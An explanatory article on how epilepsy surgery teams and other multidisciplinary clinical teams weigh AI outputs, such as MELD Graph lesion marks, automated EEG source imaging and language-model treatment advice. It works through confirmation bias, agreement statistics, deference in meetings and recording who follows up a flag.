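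This evidence is stronger if the specialist gathered it without knowing about the mark. Suppose a mark the neuroradiologist cannot confirm has a one-in-three chance of being right, as in the first section's example, and PET and EEG then both seem to fit it. The table uses invented figures for how often each test would seem to fit a real lesion and a false mark.

| When specialists read the tests | PET fits (real, false) | EEG fits (real, false) | Chance the mark is right if both fit |
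|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the mark | 60%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 94% |
| After seeing the mark | 70%, 35% | 60%, 30% | 67% |

Specialists who know where the mark is will find a match more often, because a faint change in that area now seems meaningful. This will also happen when the mark is false, so a match is weaker evidence that the mark is correct. The 94% also depends on the PET and EEG readers working separately. If the PET reader had already seen the EEG report, the team would partly be counting the EEG twice.

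Results from real patients also suggest that agreement between tests matters. *Yield of non invasive imaging in MRI negative focal epilepsy* reports on 33 patients who had surgery although their MRI showed no lesion. Most single tests predicted poorly who would benefit. When PET, a scan of blood flow during seizures and a calculation of where the EEG signals came from all agreed, the odds of controlling the seizures were 11 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of success to 92%. With so few patients, the true effect could be much smaller.

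Team meetings can change surgical plans even without AI. Josyula, Bustamante and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Multidisciplinary Epilepsy Surgical Conference on Data Interpretation and Surgical Plan*, asked 16 epilepsy specialists to record their views on 196 patients before and after the team met. Their opinion of where in the brain the seizures began changed for only 16 patients, but the plan changed for 65. Fourteen patients had implanted electrodes added to their plan, while seven could skip electrodes or other tests and go straight to surgery or ablation. The study did not compare outcomes, so the new plans were not necessarily better.

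### From a MELD mark to implanted electrodes

In their 2025 JAMA Neurology paper, Ripart and colleagues list team meetings and electrode planning among the intended uses of MELD Graph. The software's sensitivity was 64% for scans read as normal and 82% in patients who had laboratory-confirmed dysplasia and were seizure-free a year after surgery. Doctors can be most confident of the lesion's location in this second group, but a team cannot know before surgery whether its patient will be in that group.

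Each patient's MELD Graph report gives a confidence score and the features that most influenced the result. It also shows every suspected lesion on a model of the brain's surface and on the patient's scan, highlights the 20% of each marked area that most influenced the result, and compares the features with normal values. In the sample reports on the MELD Project's *MELD Graph based FCD lesion segmentation* page, some features counted against marking the area as a lesion. A surgeon can use the location and a neuroradiologist can look for the listed features, but the team still has to compare the marked area with the patient's seizures.

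A team can check how the cortex was traced even if no one can see a lesion. MELD Graph relies on another program to trace the inner and outer edges of the cortex, and a tracing error can make normal tissue look abnormal. *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm* found such errors at 25% of the false marks in patients and 16% of those in the comparison group. Correcting the tracing by hand removed or reduced the marks in three-quarters of the affected people in the comparison group. If the tracing is wrong, a team should therefore correct it and rerun the software. Correct tracing does little to confirm a mark, though, because most false marks had no such error.

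*Deep learning-based detection of focal cortical dysplasia in children* (Dell'Orco, De Vita and colleagues, 2026) tested MELD Graph on 70 children at the Charité hospital in Berlin. An experienced neuroradiologist could not verify 25 of its marks, about 21 of them in children whose original radiology reports described no lesion. A specialist in childhood epilepsy then compared the marks with the children's seizures and EEGs and found only one possible match.

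The specialist knew where the marks were, which should have made matches easier to find. The near absence of matches is therefore fairly good evidence that most of these marks were unrelated to the children's seizures. It is not proof, because scalp EEG can miss activity deep in the brain. The researchers also compared only the doubtful marks with EEG, so the study does not show how often EEG would have matched the 24 marks the neuroradiologist accepted.

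Two further marks from the software led the neuroradiologist to accept lesions that the original reports had not mentioned. Neither lesion fitted the child's symptoms or EEG, and Dell'Orco and colleagues suggest that the software may have influenced the neuroradiologist. Without the epilepsy specialist, the team might have recorded both as newly discovered lesions.

A second AI system is a poor substitute for this kind of check because it analyzes the same MRI. Dell'Orco and colleagues also tested a detector called 3D-nnUNet. Compared with using MELD Graph alone, requiring both systems to flag a child raised specificity from 47% to 89% but lowered sensitivity from 71% to 44%.

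If a mark fits some of the evidence, the team can test it with implanted electrodes, which is a much smaller step for a patient who needs electrodes anyway. *Planning stereoelectroencephalography using automated lesion detection*, a 2020 feasibility study, examined an earlier detection tool. In 13 of 21 patients whose seizures began in a limited area, the software had marked a place where electrodes recorded the start of seizures. Testing all the marks would have required about one extra electrode for every two patients, with a relatively small increase in the risk of bleeding. By the logic of treatment thresholds, a mark that is too doubtful to justify surgery can still justify an extra electrode.

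Teams also have to consider what the patient loses by waiting. *Pediatric epilepsy surgery*, a global survey, found that children have epilepsy for an average of more than five years before surgery. Ripart and colleagues note that children's mental abilities may decline during that time. Well-resourced centres often do more tests, but the survey found that the benefit of the extra tests was uncertain. If a team cannot name a scan result that would change its plan, it has little reason to make a child wait for another scan.

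### Teams that used automated EEG analysis

The MELD Project reports that more than 100 hospitals were using MELD Graph as a research tool by December 2025, but there is little research on how teams use such tools. *AI enabled decision support systems in epilepsy surgery a scoping review* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 145 studies published up to May 2025. The AI system was purely a research tool in 130 of them and part of a hospital's clinical systems in only four. Ripart and colleagues say that prospective studies still need to test whether MELD Graph speeds up diagnosis, changes treatment and improves outcomes.

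The closest comparison is with electrical source imaging, which uses EEG to estimate where in the brain abnormal signals begin. *Clinical added value of interictal automated electrical source imaging* (Santalucia, Carapancea and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 patients at a Brussels hospital whose MRI scans showed no lesion. The team first agreed on where the seizures probably began and what to do next, and recorded both in a database. After that, someone from outside the team presented the automated analysis.

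The team changed its plan for 12 patients, mostly by adding or moving electrodes. Eight of the 12 then had electrodes implanted, and in six the recordings at least partly confirmed the location the software had given. Five had surgery, and four were seizure-free a year later.

The database records what the team would have done without the software, but not whether the original plans would have worked as well. The five patients who received extra electrodes allow a fairer test, because researchers could check whether the extra electrodes or the original ones recorded the start of the seizures. The study also provides little information about results that contradict all the other evidence, because the team could disregard them. Two authors worked for the company that makes the software.

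Hyppönen, Eronen and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical utility of semi–automated EEG electric source imaging of interictal discharges*, studied the same software in 40 patients at a Finnish hospital. Team members judged that it had supported the decision in 45% of cases and made no difference in 35%, and they could not assess the rest. The software was a substantial reason for the decision, independently of other findings, in only one patient.

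The software's result helped in 17 of the 28 patients in whom it fitted the other evidence, but in only one of the seven in whom it did not. The team therefore seems to have used it mainly to support conclusions it could also reach in other ways. That protects patients from stray results, but the software will rarely correct a team that is looking in the wrong place. The members never rated the software as misleading, but they were judging their own decisions and may never have found out if a result had misled them.

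EEG analysis is also easier to verify than a mark on a normal-looking MRI. In the Finnish study, a specialist reviewed the signals before the meeting and removed some that did not come from epilepsy. A neuroradiologist who sees nothing at a marked spot cannot rule out false marks in the same way.

### Why agreement does not show who is right

Studies of other teams mostly compare a language model's recommendations with the team's. Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026) review such studies in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*. The table gives some of the results.

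| Colorectal cancer cases | Agreement with the team |
|---|---|
| 1,423 cases, three models | 62.5–65.4% |
| 100 patients, before treatment | 72.5% |
| 100 patients, after treatment | 82.8% |
| 30 patients with liver metastases | 66.7% |
| The same 30, with information on whether surgery might be possible | 93.3% |

These agreement rates do not show how accurate the models are. Suppose every case has two possible treatments, only one of them right, and the team and the model make unrelated errors. If the team is right 80% of the time and the model 70%, both will be right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so they will agree in 62%. They would agree just as often if the two accuracies were swapped, so a hospital that knew only the agreement rate could not tell whether the team or the model was more accurate.

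The study of 100 patients also compared recommendations with a German guideline. When ChatGPT-4 and the team differed substantially before treatment, the team's recommendation followed the guideline in 94.1% of cases, so a large disagreement was a reason to doubt the model. When they differed only partly, both followed it in 70% of cases, which suggests that there were often two acceptable options. But the guideline is an imperfect standard, because a team may have good reasons to depart from it for someone too frail for the usual treatment. This matters here because disagreement was more common for older patients.

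Agreement can also rise because the model receives part of the team's answer. Among the 30 patients with liver metastases, eight more of the model's recommendations matched the team's once researchers told it whether surgeons might be able to remove the tumours, a judgement that is a large part of the team's work.

Ulutaş, Altınışık and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance Between the Multidisciplinary Team and ChatGPT-4o Decisions*, compared the model's decisions with the team's on six questions for each of 47 patients with autoimmune diseases affecting the lungs. The model and the team agreed on all six for only 11 patients. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.45 for whether to do further tests to 0.67 for whether to monitor the patient without drugs.

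The reported kappa of 0.45 is doubtful. The team alone recommended further tests for 10 patients, and the model alone did so for nine. With 19 disagreements among 47 yes-or-no decisions, kappa could be no higher than about 0.2. The model also worked from written summaries, including CT findings that a radiologist had classified, so its radiological diagnoses depended partly on a human reading. It was instructed not to discuss uncertainty unless the case called for it, although a team with a difficult patient would want to know how uncertain the answer was.

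Observing what teams do with AI advice would be more informative. In their review, Nikitaras and colleagues cite a study of live meetings about several kinds of cancer, in which AI input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations and replaced 3.4%, but those changes could have been improvements or mistakes. They conclude that the evidence cannot yet show whether AI improves teams' decisions or patients' outcomes. These studies also concern treatment advice, which a team can debate using facts it already has, rather than lesions that nobody can see.

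### From one doctor in an emergency to a group discussion

The explanation doctors need may depend on how many of them are deciding and how much time they have. Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025), in *Explainable AI in medicine*, illustrate this with an imagined stroke patient. They use the scenario to argue for what future AI should do, and did not test it with doctors.

Mr Smith arrives at hospital with weakness on his right side and difficulty speaking. A junior neurologist examines him and calls a junior neuroradiologist, who finds a blocked artery on CT. Räz and colleagues think a short phrase may be enough explanation at this stage, because a longer one could delay treatment. For example, the AI might report that blood flow is low across an area much larger than the tissue already lost, which means some of the brain can still be saved. The neuroradiologist can check this on the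 scan, and still has to examine the smaller arteries that current software may miss.

Senior doctors then join the discussion. They agree to remove the clot through a catheter, but decide against clot-dissolving drugs because Mr Smith already takes a blood thinner. At 09:15 he is ready for the procedure. The group needs to know the options, their risks and what each specialist has found. An explanation of how the software detected the blockage would add little, since everyone can see the blockage.

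In a variation of the case, Mr Smith has milder symptoms and a blockage further along the artery, and the senior neurologist doubts that the procedure is worth the risk. A heatmap could not settle this, because the doctors disagree about what to do, not about the blockage. An epilepsy team with an unverified AI mark may disagree about whether the mark shows a lesion as well as what to do next. It would need the evidence for the lesion and the reasons for each possible next step, and it usually has time to consider them separately.

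### Deference and the order of opinions

Räz and colleagues also imagine a new junior doctor who notices something important but is too intimidated to mention it. They cite an estimate that communication errors, such as not speaking up, may contribute to as many as 80% of incidents that threaten patient safety. Communication errors include much more than silence in meetings, so the figure does not measure how often a team loses useful evidence because someone stays silent.

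Silence and deference can make a team less accurate. For example, if five specialists judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them follow the most senior member, the team will be right only 70% of the time, although its decision will look unanimous. The same happens if all five follow an AI score that is right 70% of the time.

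Experiments with individual readers have shown that wrong AI advice can sway a doctor who has already reached a diagnosis. The Brussels and Finnish studies cannot show whether a team meeting corrects or amplifies this effect, because they recorded what the team decided but not who spoke first or who changed their mind.

Räz and colleagues suggest that future AI might notice a silent team member and encourage them to speak. They acknowledge that such systems are a long way off and that staff might reject them. It would be simpler for the chair to ask each member for an opinion, starting with the most junior. It would also help to record a plan before seeing the software's result, as the Brussels team did. The neuroradiologist may need to see the mark to find a faint lesion, but could first record a reading without it. The specialists who interpret the EEG and PET don't need the mark and could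 finish their reports before learning where it is.

### Who follows up a flag

A team can discuss a flag carefully and still leave nobody responsible for it. *From Variant Interpretation to Biomarker Translation* (Zhang, Lang and Liu, 2026) describes this problem for genetic and molecular tests. When results are suggestive but not definite, it may be unclear who should interpret them, explain them to the patient and act on them. Similarly, a neuroradiologist who sees no lesion at a MELD mark could leave it out of the report, the epilepsy specialist could assume that a colleague has ruled it out, and the surgeon could never hear about it.

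The obvious remedy is to name one person who will arrange the next test, tell the family and report the result to the team by a set date. That person also needs enough staff, which the hospital in Ningbo lacked when it tried to contact everyone whose scan needed follow-up.

The record should include the mark's location, its confidence score and the software version. In Berlin, MELD Graph's specificity seemed much better with a newer type of scan, but the difference disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis with a slightly later version of the software. The team should also record the lowest confidence score it would consider, because Ripart and colleagues leave that choice to each user. Otherwise, a later reader may not know whether the team rejected a mark with a 7% confidence score or never looked at it.

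When a team member dissents, the team should record the reason as well as the person's name. Suppose an epilepsy specialist objects to testing a mark in the frontal lobe because the EEG suggests that seizures begin in the temporal lobe. If a longer recording a year later shows seizures beginning in the frontal lobe, the team can see that the objection no longer applies and return to the mark without waiting for someone to rediscover the mark.
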